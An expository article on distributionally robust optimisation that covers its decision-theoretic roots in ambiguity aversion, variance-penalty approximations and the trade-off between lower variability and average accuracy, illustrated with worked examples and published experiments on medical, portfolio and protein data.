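# Training models against a set of plausible data distributions: lower variability and its cost in average accuracy

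## One estimated distribution or a set of plausible ones

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of fitting a statistical model, or making another decision from data, when nobody knows exactly which probability distribution generates the data. The ordinary procedure estimates one distribution from a sample and picks the model that does best under it. DRO instead considers a set of distributions that are plausible given the sample, and penalises models that do badly under some of them. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Economists derived much the same rule from the way people bet when they do not know the odds. In machine learning, DRO is attractive because it makes performance vary less, but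 a long-standing concern is that it reduces average accuracy somewhat.

### Ordinary training on a small sample

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in a model, such as the coefficients of a regression or the weights of a neural network, and let ξ stand for one case: a patient, say, with her measurements and her outcome. The loss ℓ(θ, ξ) is the model's error score on that case. If cases come from a distribution P, the risk is the average loss under P:

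R_P(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, ξ)], where ξ follows P.

Anyone who knew the true distribution would simply choose the θ with the lowest risk under it. What people have instead is a sample of n cases, ξ₁ to ξₙ. Ordinary training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), puts probability 1/n on each of these cases, treats the resulting "empirical distribution" P̂ₙ as though it were the true one, and chooses θ to minimise

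(1/n) [ℓ(θ, ξ₁) + … + ℓ(θ, ξₙ)].

The substitution usually does little harm when data are plentiful, but it can matter a good deal when there are few cases. Suppose that outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, that the model predicts the same number θ for every case, and that the loss is the squared error. The risk is then 1 + (θ − 1)², so the best possible model, θ = 1, has a risk of 1. Ordinary training sets θ to the sample mean. With five training cases, the trained model's risk averages 1.20 over all possible samples, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With a hundred cases, the average is 1.01 and the standard deviation 0.014. The loss on the training cases does not reveal this problem, since with five cases it averages 0.80, which is lower than the best model's risk on new cases.

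The gap arises because minimisation favours values of θ that perform well on the sample partly by chance. Several fields have found this effect independently, and Kuhn and colleagues list overfitting, the optimizer's curse and optimization bias as names for it.

*Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* points out that a different sample of the same size, from the same population and with the same method, could have produced a very different model, and that a patient's estimated chance of disease may differ greatly among these models. Small datasets make this worse. Statisticians can expose the problem with the bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from the existing one with replacement and refitting the model to each. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* reviews an early investigation in which Altman and Andersen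 did this for a survival model with automatic selection of predictors. The intervals around each patient's estimated risk were markedly wider than those based on the original model alone.

### Known odds and unknown odds

A small sample, then, leaves many distributions in play. Economists have a vocabulary for such situations. Under risk, in their sense of the word, a person knows the probabilities and is uncertain only about the outcome. Under ambiguity she does not know the probabilities either. (The risk R_P(θ) above is an average loss, an unfortunate but settled second use of the word.)

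The standard illustration goes back to *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) uses a version with two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and urn B holds an unknown mixture. A person picks an urn and a colour, draws a ball, and wins $100 if the colour matches. People are typically indifferent between the two colours, but they prefer to draw from urn A whichever colour they bet on.

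No single probability of black in urn B can account for this. A person who prefers urn A when betting on black must put the probability of black in urn B below one half. If she also prefers urn A when betting on red, she must put the probability of red in urn B below one half too, but the two probabilities must add up to one. Yet the behaviour is deliberate and orderly. Ellsberg describes people as acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate, though they do not expect the worst.

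Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the choice with a set of probabilities. The person has too little information about urn B to settle on one probability, so she considers several and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff across them. If she thinks urn B might hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls, and we measure value in dollars, a bet on either colour is worth $30 to her from urn B and $50 from urn A.

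Suppose she now tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B. If p is the share of black balls, her chance of winning is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half for every p. Each bet alone is worth only $30 to her, but the combined bet is worth $50 because one part does well for the values of p where the other does badly. Gilboa and Schmeidler make this preference for hedging an axiom by assuming that a person who is indifferent between two acts likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one. They also weaken the classical independence axiom, under which mixing two acts with the same third act never changes their order, by applying it only when the third act has a constant payoff. Together with some routine conditions, these axioms hold exactly when the person ranks acts by their minimum expected utility over some closed, convex set of probabilities. The theorem, published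 in its final form in 1989, is now the usual economic foundation for DRO.

Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, translate this setup to model training. Choosing θ corresponds to choosing a bet, a plausible data distribution corresponds to a possible mixture of balls, and the risk R_P(θ) replaces expected utility, except that lower is better. As with the coin toss, evenness is valuable, so a model gains if its risk is about the same whichever plausible distribution is the true one.

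### Average, worst case and smooth criterion

The obvious way to score a model over many distributions is to give each one a probability and average the risks. Bariletto and colleagues point out that this average equals the risk under the average distribution, so the set reduces to a single distribution and disagreement within it has no effect on the score. This average is therefore neutral towards ambiguity. If the average distribution is the empirical one, the result is ordinary training. If it mixes the empirical distribution with a prior guess, the result is ordinary training plus a penalty term, which statisticians call regularisation.

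Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does take account of disagreement. In training it becomes

minimise over θ the maximum of R_P(θ) over all P in 𝒫,

where 𝒫 is the ambiguity set, the collection of distributions that the modeller treats as plausible. A common choice is every distribution within some distance ε of the empirical one. A softer version admits all distributions but charges for implausible ones: it replaces the maximum risk by the maximum of R_P(θ) − D(P, P̂ₙ)/δ, where D measures how far P lies from the sample. Both ε and δ are robustness parameters, and a larger value of either means more caution.

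A third criterion comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. It keeps the probabilities over distributions, as the plain average does, but averages φ(R_P(θ)) instead of R_P(θ), where φ is an increasing function. In the economic original, which deals in utility, a concave φ expresses aversion to ambiguity. For risks, φ must be convex. An increase in risk under one distribution then counts for more than an equal decrease under another that starts from the same level, and uneven models lose ground. With the exponential choice φ(R) = exp(R/β), one can take the logarithm of the average and multiply by β, which changes no ranking and brings the score back to the scale of the risks themselves:

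score = β log(mean of exp(R/β)).

Here a smaller β means more aversion.

The criteria can favor different models. Suppose two distributions are equally plausible. Model A has a risk of 0.40 under the first and 0.60 under the second, while model B has risks of 0.20 and 0.75.

| Model | Risk, first distribution | Risk, second distribution | Average | Worst case | Smooth score, β = 5 | Smooth score, β = 1 |
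|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.60 | 0.501 | 0.505 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.475 | 0.75 | 0.483 | 0.512 |

B is better on average, but A is better in the worst case. Which has the better smooth score depends on β, and the order changes near β = 1.3. At β = 5, both scores are close to the plain averages and B is better. At β = 1, the penalty for B's unevenness outweighs its lower average, and A scores better. The smooth score approaches the average as β grows without limit and the worst case as β shrinks towards zero, so the smooth criterion lies between the other two.

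Bariletto and colleagues cite a result showing that the exponential version is equivalent to taking a worst case over the probabilities of the distributions, with a penalty for moving those probabilities away from their starting values. The penalty is β times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. For model B at β = 1, the weight on the unfavourable distribution rises from 0.50 to 0.63. For model A it rises only to 0.55, because that model's loss differs less between the distributions. This is close to what Ellsberg described, where the bad case is treated as somewhat more likely than the best estimate implies, but not as certain.

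In the working paper that preceded their article, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) object that the set of distributions in the worst-case rule mixes what a person believes with how much she dislikes not knowing. If one analyst uses a larger set than another, she may have less information or she may just be more cautious, and the set alone does not reveal which. The smooth criterion separates the two by using probabilities over distributions to express the belief and φ to express the attitude. In one of their examples, a manager hears different chances of success from different experts and has some opinion of how credible each expert is, but the worst-case rule does not take that opinion into account.

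This separation makes the smooth score less sensitive than the worst case to unlikely distributions. If the example also includes a third, far-fetched distribution with a probability of 1%, under which model A has a risk of 0.90 and model B a risk of 0.80, those risks become the worst cases and B overtakes A. The smooth score at β = 1 barely changes, to 0.510 for A and 0.516 for B, so A stays ahead. The smooth score does, however, require someone to supply the probabilities. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives the criterion firmer foundations by deriving it from axioms about choice. It also studies the special case in which a person believes that enough data would reveal the true distribution. Training on a random sample fits this case, and one method for it takes its probabilities over distributions from a Dirichlet process, a statistical model of an unknown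 distribution.

### Two meanings of steadier

A claim that a method makes performance steadier can refer to either of two quantities. Spread across cases is the variance of one fixed model's loss from one case to another, which users of that model encounter in everyday use. Variability across training samples is how much the trained model's risk changes when the same procedure runs on a different sample of the same size. This is a property of the procedure, and someone who trains only one model never observes it directly.

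A procedure's loss can vary widely across cases while its risk stays the same across training samples, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a hospital predicts how long patients stay, with the error in days as the loss. Half of the patients stay four days and half stay eight. One procedure always predicts four days. Its error is zero for half of the patients and four days for the rest, so its risk is 2 and the variance across cases is 4, but the risk does not change with the training sample. Another procedure produces models that err by the same amount on every patient, either one day or three days depending on the training sample, with equal probability. Each model's loss has no variance across cases, but the risk is 1 or 3, with a variance of 1 across samples. Averaged over samples, both procedures have a risk of 2.

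The first procedure also shows why low variability in an experiment is worth something only alongside a good average risk: any rule that ignores its data has no variability across training samples. In the earlier one-number example, with five cases and a true mean of 1, ordinary training had an average risk of 1.20 and a standard deviation of 0.28. Always predicting zero gives a risk of 2 and a standard deviation of zero. Multiplying the sample mean by five-sixths, which pulls the prediction a little towards zero, improves both figures, to 1.17 and 0.23. But that factor suits a true mean of 1. If the true mean is 3, the same rule has an average risk of 1.39 and a standard deviation of 0.42, both worse than ordinary training. This matters for robust training because several of its versions are equivalent to familiar penalties that pull estimates in this way.

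The two quantities are related for a fixed model, because the variance of its average loss over n training cases equals the variance of its loss across cases divided by n. A model with a small spread therefore has a training score that is a more reliable guide to its risk, which is one reason why some robust methods amount to a penalty on the variance of the losses. The worst-case and smooth scores compare one model's risks under different distributions, all plausible given one sample, rather than measuring either quantity. A model with even risks across that set may also come out much the same when the sample changes, but this does not follow by definition.

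### Too little data or a different future

People use robust training for two reasons, which call for different sets of distributions. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish between having a sample too small to determine the distribution that produced it and using the model on cases from a different distribution, which is called distribution shift. Shift may occur because an opponent manipulates the data, or because the model is used on a population that differs slightly from the one that supplied the training cases.

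If sampling error is the only concern, the set should shrink as data accumulate. Kuhn and colleagues note that when the empirical distribution converges to the true one and the set's radius falls to zero, the robust problem becomes the ordinary problem under the true distribution. Robustness is then useful only while samples are small. If the concern is distribution shift, more data are not a reason to shrink the set, since even a million records from one hospital do not show what another hospital's patients will be like. A method tuned for sampling error may offer little protection against distribution shift, and an experiment on random splits of one dataset tests only protection against sampling error.

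Blanchet and colleagues add a third problem, faulty data, and assign it to robust statistics. The data is corrupted before training, so the statistician tries to undo the damage and can be somewhat optimistic about which cases to trust. DRO deals with a mismatch that arises after training, so the modeller prepares for the worst. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) lists the same three problems in chronological order, as contamination, sampling, and the shift from training to use, and also reserves DRO for errors that appear after training.

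### When the set is too large

The main case against robust training is that too large a set leads to unnecessary caution. Consider a model C with a risk of 0.59 under both distributions of the earlier example. Under the worst-case rule, C beats model A because its highest risk is 0.59 and A's is 0.60. Choosing C over A lowers the risk by 0.01 if the second distribution is the true one, but raises it by 0.19 if the first is. Few people would choose C if they thought the two distributions equally likely.

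Early work on DRO often used sets that are too large by construction, because they admit every distribution with a given mean and variance. For example, a fair coin that pays +1 or −1 has mean 0 and variance 1, as does a gamble that pays nothing 99 per cent of the time and otherwise pays +10 or −10 with equal chances. A modest sample is enough to tell them apart, but the set includes both. Kuhn and colleagues observe that sets of this kind always include distributions that ample data would safely rule out. Blanchet and colleagues add that even when the limits on the mean and variance are tightened close to zero, the set still includes distributions that may be far from the true one. The resulting model can be too cautious, except where the best choice of θ depends only on means and variances. Sets built around the empirical distribution avoid this problem because the modeller can make them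 as small as she likes.

The modeller must also choose the size of the set. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) examines the effect of this choice on controllers, rules that steer a system subject to random disturbances. The researchers varied the set's radius from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴ and measured the expected cost under the true distribution, averaged over 200 trials. At a radius of zero, all the robust controllers coincide with the one based on the sample average, the counterpart of ordinary training. Increasing the radius at first improved every robust controller, but past a certain size several became too conservative and their costs rose again. The best radius lay in between, but finding it exactly requires knowledge of the true distribution, which the modeller doesn't have.

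## Penalising uneven losses: breast cancer, portfolio and document data

The average accuracy given up for robustness is easiest to calculate when every plausible distribution is a reweighting of the sample. A reweighting Q gives case i a weight qᵢ instead of 1/n, with the weights adding up to one. If some kind of patient is twice as common in the population as in the sample, a reweighting can represent this by doubling those patients' weights, but it cannot add a kind of patient that the sample lacks. For such distributions, a small amount of robustness has nearly the same effect as adding a multiple of the variance of the losses to their average.

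### A worst case with a price

To measure how far a reweighting departs from the sample, take a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and f′(1) = 0, and compute

D(Q, P̂ₙ) = (1/n) [f(nq₁) + … + f(nqₙ)].

Each nqᵢ is the ratio of a case's new weight to its old one. D is zero when all the ratios equal one and grows as they move away from one. Statisticians call a measure of this form an f-divergence. It is the relative entropy when f(t) = t log t − t + 1, the form used in *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023), and the chi-square divergence when f(t) = ½(t − 1)². Both functions satisfy f″(1) = 1.

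Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, use the softer version of the worst-case rule, with D as the basis of the charge. They work with rewards. In terms of losses, and writing ℓᵢ for the model's loss on case i, the robust score is

maximum over Q of [q₁ℓ₁ + … + qₙℓₙ − D(Q, P̂ₙ)/δ].

A larger δ makes departures from the sample cheaper, and as δ approaches zero the score becomes the ordinary average.

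This looks like a hard problem, with n unknown weights for every candidate model, but it reduces to a search for one number. Attach a Lagrange multiplier c to the condition that the weights add up to one. Each weight can then be optimised separately, and the score becomes

minimum over c of [c + (1/δ) × mean of f\*(δ(ℓᵢ − c))],

where f\*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over all t, known as the convex conjugate of f. This is the dual form of the problem. Anyone who can minimise an average over θ can minimise this expression over θ and c together. The slope of f\* also yields the weights, since nqᵢ = f\*′(δ(ℓᵢ − c)) at the best c, a relation that *On the Distributional Robustness of Finite Rational Inattention Models* (2022) uses to recover the worst-case distribution.

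For relative entropy, f\*(s) = eˢ − 1. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives exp(δc) = mean of exp(δℓᵢ), and substituting this back gives

robust score = (1/δ) log(mean of exp(δℓᵢ)),

with each weight qᵢ proportional to exp(δℓᵢ). The formula has the same shape as the exponential smooth score, with δ in place of 1/β, but it averages over losses on individual cases instead of risks under different distributions. It therefore acts directly on spread across cases.

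Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on nine cases and 2.0 on a tenth, so its average loss is 0.29. With δ at 0.5, the weight on the bad case rises from 0.10 to 0.22, and the weight on each of the others falls to 0.086. The average loss under these weights is 0.524, and subtracting a penalty of 0.130 for departing from the sample gives a robust score of 0.394. A second model with a loss of 0.35 on every case scores 0.35 whatever the value of δ, because reweighting equal losses changes nothing. The first model has the lower average loss, but the second has the lower robust score once δ exceeds about 0.3. At δ = 5, more than 99.9% of the weight falls on the first model's bad case.

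### Where the variance comes from

The link to the variance takes only a few lines. Write nqᵢ = 1 + uᵢ, where the uᵢ average zero. For small changes, f(1 + uᵢ) is close to ½f″(1)uᵢ². The reweighting raises the average loss by the mean of uᵢℓᵢ, and the charge for it is f″(1)/(2δ) times the mean of uᵢ². The best compromise is uᵢ = δ(ℓᵢ − m)/f″(1), where m is the average loss, so each case gains or loses weight in proportion to how far its loss lies above or below the average. This raises the average loss by δV/f″(1), where V is the variance of the losses, and the charge takes back exactly half of that. Hence

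robust score ≈ m + δV/(2f″(1)).

For the ten cases, V is 0.325 and the formula gives 0.371, compared with the exact score of 0.394. Most of the difference comes from skewness, because one bad case creates a long upper tail that adds 0.021 through a term in δ². At δ = 0.1, the exact score is 0.307 and the approximate score is 0.306. The choice of f hardly matters when δ is small, since the formula depends on f only through f″(1), but it affects how the score treats extreme losses when δ is large.

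### Why a little robustness costs little

Suppose that one patient in five has a complication after an operation. A model predicts the same probability θ for every patient, and the loss is the squared difference between θ and the outcome, coded as 1 for a complication and 0 otherwise. The best prediction is θ = 0.20, which has a loss of 0.04 for most patients and 0.64 for those with a complication. A robust model predicts a higher probability, to reduce the large losses. If the true distribution is known, the relative-entropy score gives these results:

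| δ | Best θ | Risk | Variance of the loss across patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.1600 | 0.0576 |
| 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.1625 | 0.0400 |
| 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.1700 | 0.0256 |
| 4.90 | 0.40 | 0.2000 | 0.0064 |

Moving from 0.20 to 0.25 raises the risk by 1.6% and cuts the variance by 31%. Moving from 0.30 to 0.40 cuts the variance by a similar absolute amount but raises the risk twelve times as much. This is because the risk is flat at its lowest point, so a small step away from the best model changes it very little. The variance need not be flat there, and it begins to fall at once. The table also shows a drawback that the risk figures understate. At δ = 0.58 the model predicts complications for 25% of patients when the true figure is 20%, which would matter to a hospital that uses the prediction to decide how many beds it needs.

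The main theorem of Gotoh and colleagues extends this argument to models trained on samples. They consider the loss of the trained model on one new case and take its mean and variance over both the training sample and the new case. Let g be the covariance between the loss and its gradient at the best model, H the matrix of second derivatives of the risk there, and K = gᵀH⁻¹g. With f″(1) = 1, their result for losses is

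mean loss at δ = mean loss at 0 + ½Kδ² + aδ/n + smaller terms,

variance at δ = variance at 0 − 2Kδ + smaller terms.

Halving δ therefore halves the reduction in variance but cuts the main part of the increase in risk to a quarter. In the complication example K is 0.018, so δ = 0.1 would lower the variance by about 6% and raise the risk by less than 0.1%. The theorem assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss and applies to small δ and large n. It gives no guarantee for large δ, and in the paper's experiments with large δ the average worsens faster and the variance hardly improves.

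The constant a in the term aδ/n can be positive or negative. It arises because a trained model's parameters fluctuate from sample to sample, and since the risk curves upwards around the best model, fluctuation in either direction raises the average risk. Robust training changes the size of the fluctuations and moves the model to a point where the curvature may differ. If the combined effect is favourable, a small enough δ improves even the average loss, because a term in δ outweighs a term in δ² when δ is close to zero. The gain is small and disappears as n grows. Henry Lam has since proved a more general limit on such gains in large samples. If the combined effect is unfavourable, slight optimism would improve the average instead. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that optimism makes the decision more sensitive to errors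 in the model, which defeats the original purpose.

In some problems K is zero. One example, from *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016), is linear regression with squared error, a correctly specified model and normal noise. The loss and its gradient are then uncorrelated at the true coefficients, so the robust estimate is as efficient as the ordinary one in large samples. By the formulas above, the order-δ reduction in variance is also zero, because the correct regression line already locally minimises the spread of squared errors. This kind of robust training can give up average accuracy for lower variability only where a different model would have more even losses.

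### Which variance falls

The variance in the theorem is the trained models' average spread across cases plus the variance of their risk across training samples. In the earlier example with normal outcomes and five training cases, ordinary training has a total variance of 2.88, of which 2.80 is spread across cases and 0.08 is variability across training samples. With more data, the second part shrinks much faster than the first.

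In the proof, the reduction of order δ comes entirely from spread across cases. Variability across training samples can increase. In the complication example, with training samples of 100 patients, raising δ from 0 to 0.58 lowers the average spread across patients from 0.059 to 0.041 but raises the standard deviation of the trained model's risk across samples from about 0.002 to about 0.004. This happens because the robust model sits on a slope of the risk curve, where an error in θ changes the risk more than it does near the flat bottom, where the ordinary model sits. Both standard deviations are tiny next to a risk of 0.16, and a different loss or dataset could behave differently. Still, a large fall in the combined variance does not establish that retraining on a new sample would give a steadier risk.

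### Breast cancer and portfolios

Gotoh and colleagues first applied the method to logistic regression, using the Wisconsin breast cancer data to train models that estimate the probability that a tumour is malignant. They used 569 cases and 10 measurements of each tumour. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct diagnosis. They drew 25 bootstrap samples, trained a model on each for a range of values of δ, and evaluated every model on the original data.

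At δ = 0.2, the average log-likelihood was 1.1% better than with ordinary training, and the variance was 33% lower. At δ = 0.4, the average was about the same as with ordinary training, and the variance was almost 40% lower. The sample-size term is favourable here, so robustness did not lower the average, at least up to δ = 0.4. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original cases, so evaluation on the original data is not quite a test on new patients. The researchers separately trained on the first 285 cases and evaluated on the other 284, using only three measurements that earlier work had found most predictive. The values of δ that looked good in the bootstrap also gave good log-likelihoods on the held-out half.

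The portfolio problem was deliberately harder. The researchers had to divide a budget among ten American industry portfolios, using only 50 monthly returns, from April 1968 to June 1972, to estimate the joint distribution of the ten assets. They measured the result by an exponential utility, −exp(−return), and limited each holding to between −1 and 1 times the budget. Average utility over 50 bootstrap samples was highest at δ = 0 and fell with every increase in δ, although robustness might be expected to improve the average when there is so little data. The variance fell much faster than the average. At δ = 3, the variance was 42% lower and expected utility was 0.07% lower.

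If returns enter the formula as decimals, as the range of δ suggests, the utility of an ordinary month is close to −1. A 0.07% loss of utility is then equivalent to losing about 0.07 percentage points of certain return a month, or roughly 0.8 points a year. Many investors would accept this for a 42% reduction in variance, but they would notice it. Exponential utility already accounts for risk aversion, so the robust portfolio gives up some expected utility to be more cautious than that aversion justifies under the estimated distribution.

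The researchers also tested the portfolios on three later periods of about four years each, from July 1972 to March 1985. In every period, a larger δ lowered both the average utility and its variance, as in the bootstrap. These tests are more demanding than a random split because markets change between periods. The results support the trade-off that the theory predicts, but give no evidence that robustness improves the average when conditions shift.

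### Choosing δ from a frontier

An investor who chose δ by average performance alone, as people usually choose the settings of a machine-learning method, would pick zero for the portfolios and get no robustness at all. On the cancer data she would pick 0.2 and miss the further reduction in variance at 0.4, which cost nothing relative to ordinary training. Gotoh and colleagues therefore suggest looking at the mean and the variance together. Their procedure has four steps:

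1. Draw a bootstrap sample of n cases from the original data.
2. Train a robust model on it for each δ in a list of candidates, including zero.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of each model's loss on the original data.
4. Repeat this many times. For each δ, average the means, then add the average of the variances to the variance of the means.

Plotting the mean and variance for every value of δ gives a curve that the researchers call the robust mean-variance frontier. It starts at ordinary training and usually runs steeply towards lower variance before bending towards a worse mean. The modeller picks a δ before the bend. The published curves show only the total variance, but step 4 calculates its two parts separately, so she could also plot each part to see which kind of variability she is reducing.

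The bootstrap curve is an estimate and is least reliable when data are scarce. The researchers examined it in a simulated inventory problem in which a shop decides how much to order. Demand averages 10 units in 70% of periods and 100 in the rest. They rescaled the bootstrap curve and the true out-of-sample curve, then compared them for samples of 10, 30 and 50 observations. Rescaling is fair because the choice of δ depends on the shape of the trade-off, not its absolute level. The curves' shapes became more similar as the sample grew.

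For the portfolios, the variance fell quickly up to about δ = 5 and slowly after that, and the researchers considered a value between 2 and 5 reasonable. They compared this with a common recommendation in the robust optimisation literature, to choose an ambiguity set that contains the true distribution with a probability of 90%, 95% or 99%. The values of δ that produce the same portfolios as these sets were 55, 58 and 63, more than ten times the middle of the range based on the frontier. These portfolios had low variance in the later periods, but their expected utility was substantially lower.

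The confidence levels give such high values because the set must cover the entire distribution of returns, which here means the weights of all 50 months at once. This is much more demanding than covering the expected utility of a given portfolio, which is a single average. As a rough comparison, the usual chi-square threshold at the 95% level is 66 for 49 free weights and 3.8 for one average. Switching between 90% and 99% makes little difference, because the threshold for the full set of weights only moves from 62 to 75. An investor who considers only conventional confidence levels therefore never sees the moderate solutions.

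In their later paper, Gotoh and colleagues argue that the penalty should be an objective in its own right. They define a decision's worst-case sensitivity as the rate at which its worst-case loss rises when the ambiguity set begins to expand from the single estimated distribution. For sets based on a smooth f-divergence, this rate is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss. For sets based on total variation, another measure of distance between distributions, it is the gap between the highest and lowest possible losses. On this view, reporting only a robust decision's average loss omits what the decision was meant to improve. This is a fair reply to the complaint that robust methods rarely improve the average by much, but it assumes the user cares about sensitivity or spread for its own sake, and a hospital that treats thousands of patients and wants the lowest total error may not.

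### A fixed ball instead of a penalty

Instead of charging for departures from the sample, one can forbid those beyond a limit. The ambiguity set is then a ball, which contains every reweighting with D(Q, P̂ₙ) ≤ ε. The same approximation as before applies, except that the reweighting now uses up the whole allowance and pays no charge. The worst-case average becomes

m + √(2εV/f″(1)) + smaller terms,

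so the ball penalises the standard deviation of the losses, while the price version penalises their variance. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, set ε = ρ/n for a fixed number ρ. The ball then shrinks as data accumulate, and the penalty becomes a multiple of √(V/n), the standard error of the average loss. With a well-chosen ρ, the robust score is an upper confidence limit for risk.

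For the chi-square divergence the formula is often exact. Duchi and Namkoong prove this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the weights that maximise the average loss are

qᵢ = (1/n) [1 + √(2ε/V) (ℓᵢ − m)],

provided that none of them is negative. For the ten cases with one bad loss and ε = 0.1, the weight on the bad case is 0.234, the others are 0.085, and the worst-case average is 0.545. If some weight would be negative, the formula overstates the worst case, but by no more than 2ε times the range of the losses.

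The ban on negative weights also makes the method practical. Minimising m + √(2εV) directly, without the ball, can give a case a negative weight. If the example is reversed, so that nine cases have a loss of 2.0 and one has a loss of 0.1, the formula gives the easy case a weight of −0.034. The penalised score would then improve if the model did worse on that case, because the losses would be more even. In the ball version, weights cannot fall below zero, so raising the loss on a case never improves the score.

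This also has a computational benefit. If the loss is convex in θ, every average with non-negative weights is convex, and so is the maximum of such averages. A search therefore cannot get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. A direct variance penalty does not preserve convexity, even for simple losses. Duchi and Namkoong give the example of the absolute error |θ − X|, where X takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability. The standard deviation of this loss has several separate low points as θ varies. Kuhn and colleagues note that minimising a combination of mean and variance is NP-hard even for convex losses, so no efficient general method is known. They describe the worst case over a ball as a convex substitute.

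Training then alternates between two steps. The first finds the worst-case weights for the current model, which takes little more time than sorting the losses. The second is a gradient step in which each case counts in proportion to its weight. Cases with high losses have more influence, and the weights change as the model improves on them. If a case has a high loss because its label is wrong, the method still gives it more weight.

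Statistical theory offers a way to choose ρ. Duchi and colleagues consider the lowest achievable average loss under each distribution in the ball. They show that, with f″(1) = 2 and ρ = 3.84, the smallest and largest of these values form a 95% confidence interval for the lowest possible risk in large samples. Because 3.84 is the chi-square threshold for a single quantity, this ball is far smaller than one that must cover the whole distribution. But the guarantee applies only to the interval as an estimate of the lowest possible risk. It does not show that a model trained with this ρ performs better than one trained with another value, and the objection to conventional confidence levels also applies here.

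### How large the gain and the loss can be

For smooth problems with a single best model, Duchi and Namkoong show that if ρ stays fixed as the sample grows, the robust parameters have the same large-sample variance as the ordinary ones but a bias of order √(ρ/n). This bias raises the average risk by an amount proportional to ρ/n. Ordinary training's excess over the best possible risk is also of order 1/n, so the increase does not become relatively smaller with more data. The increase depends on how quickly the standard deviation of the loss changes near the best model, and vanishes if the standard deviation does not change there.

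The opposite can happen when the best model also has very even losses. Duchi and Namkoong construct an example in which the task is to estimate the median of X, which is 0 with probability 1/√n, where n is the sample size, and otherwise equally likely to be −1 or 1. The loss is |θ − X| − |X|, so the correct answer, θ = 0, has zero loss on every case. A slight surplus of ones or minus ones in the sample can push the ordinary estimate to 1 or −1. When n is at least 20, ordinary training has an excess risk of at least 1/√n with a probability of at least 8.8%. The robust model's excess risk is at most 45 log(n)/n with a probability of at least 1 − 4/n. This bound shrinks much faster as n grows, but it does not fall below 1/√n until n is around 330,000, so the example shows that robust training can have an advantage more than it shows a practical one.

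A simulation in the same paper measures variability across training samples. The model has 50 parameters, and the loss is a quadratic function with its lowest point at v, plus random noise multiplied by θ − v, so the noise vanishes at θ = v. The researchers trained on 1,200 independent samples for each setting. With 100 cases and the strongest noise, the average risk was 4.15 for ordinary training and 0.71 for robust training, and the variance of the risk across training samples fell from 0.74 to 0.09. With 1,000 cases, the average risk was 0.42 for ordinary training and practically zero for robust training.

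Both the average and the variability across samples improve greatly, but Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that the setting favours their method. The model with the lowest risk also has no spread across cases, so penalising spread leads to the best model. In the complication example, where the most accurate prediction and the most even one differ, the same penalty moved the model away from the best prediction. The effect on variability across training samples therefore depends on whether the most accurate model is also the most even.

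### Rare and common classes

Duchi and Namkoong then turned to real classification problems where some classes are rarer than others. An ordinary classifier can reach a low average loss by doing well on the common class, and the rare class then accounts for many of the highest losses. A method that gives more weight to high losses should improve results on the rare class, without knowing which cases belong to which class.

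One dataset has 6,590 short protein sequences, 1,360 of which an enzyme of the HIV-1 virus cuts in the middle. The task is to predict which sequences the enzyme will cut. The researchers trained a logistic classifier on a random nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this process for a total of 50 runs. All the classifiers in this comparison had the same limit on the total size of their coefficients.

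| Training | Error, all sequences | Error, cut (rare) | Error, not cut (common) | Average logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% | 0.171 |
| ρ = 100 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% | 0.176 |
| ρ = 1,000 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% | 0.194 |
| ρ = 10,000 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% | 0.303 |

The error on the rare class fell by about four percentage points, while the error on the common class hardly changed. Each test set had only 659 sequences, so the results varied noticeably from split to split. Puzzlingly, the average logistic loss in the last column, which the classifier was supposed to keep low, rose by 78% from the first row to the last, even though the classifier made fewer mistakes.

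Duchi and Namkoong say they cannot explain this, but arithmetic shows how it can happen. If a classifier lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.80 in an easy case, the logistic loss rises from 0.01 to 0.22, but the classification remains right. If it raises that probability from 0.45 to 0.55 in a hard case, the loss falls only from 0.80 to 0.60, but the classification changes from wrong to right. A classifier that is less confident in many easy cases but gets a few more hard ones right can therefore have a higher average loss and fewer errors. Whether it is better depends on whether people use its probabilities or only its decisions.

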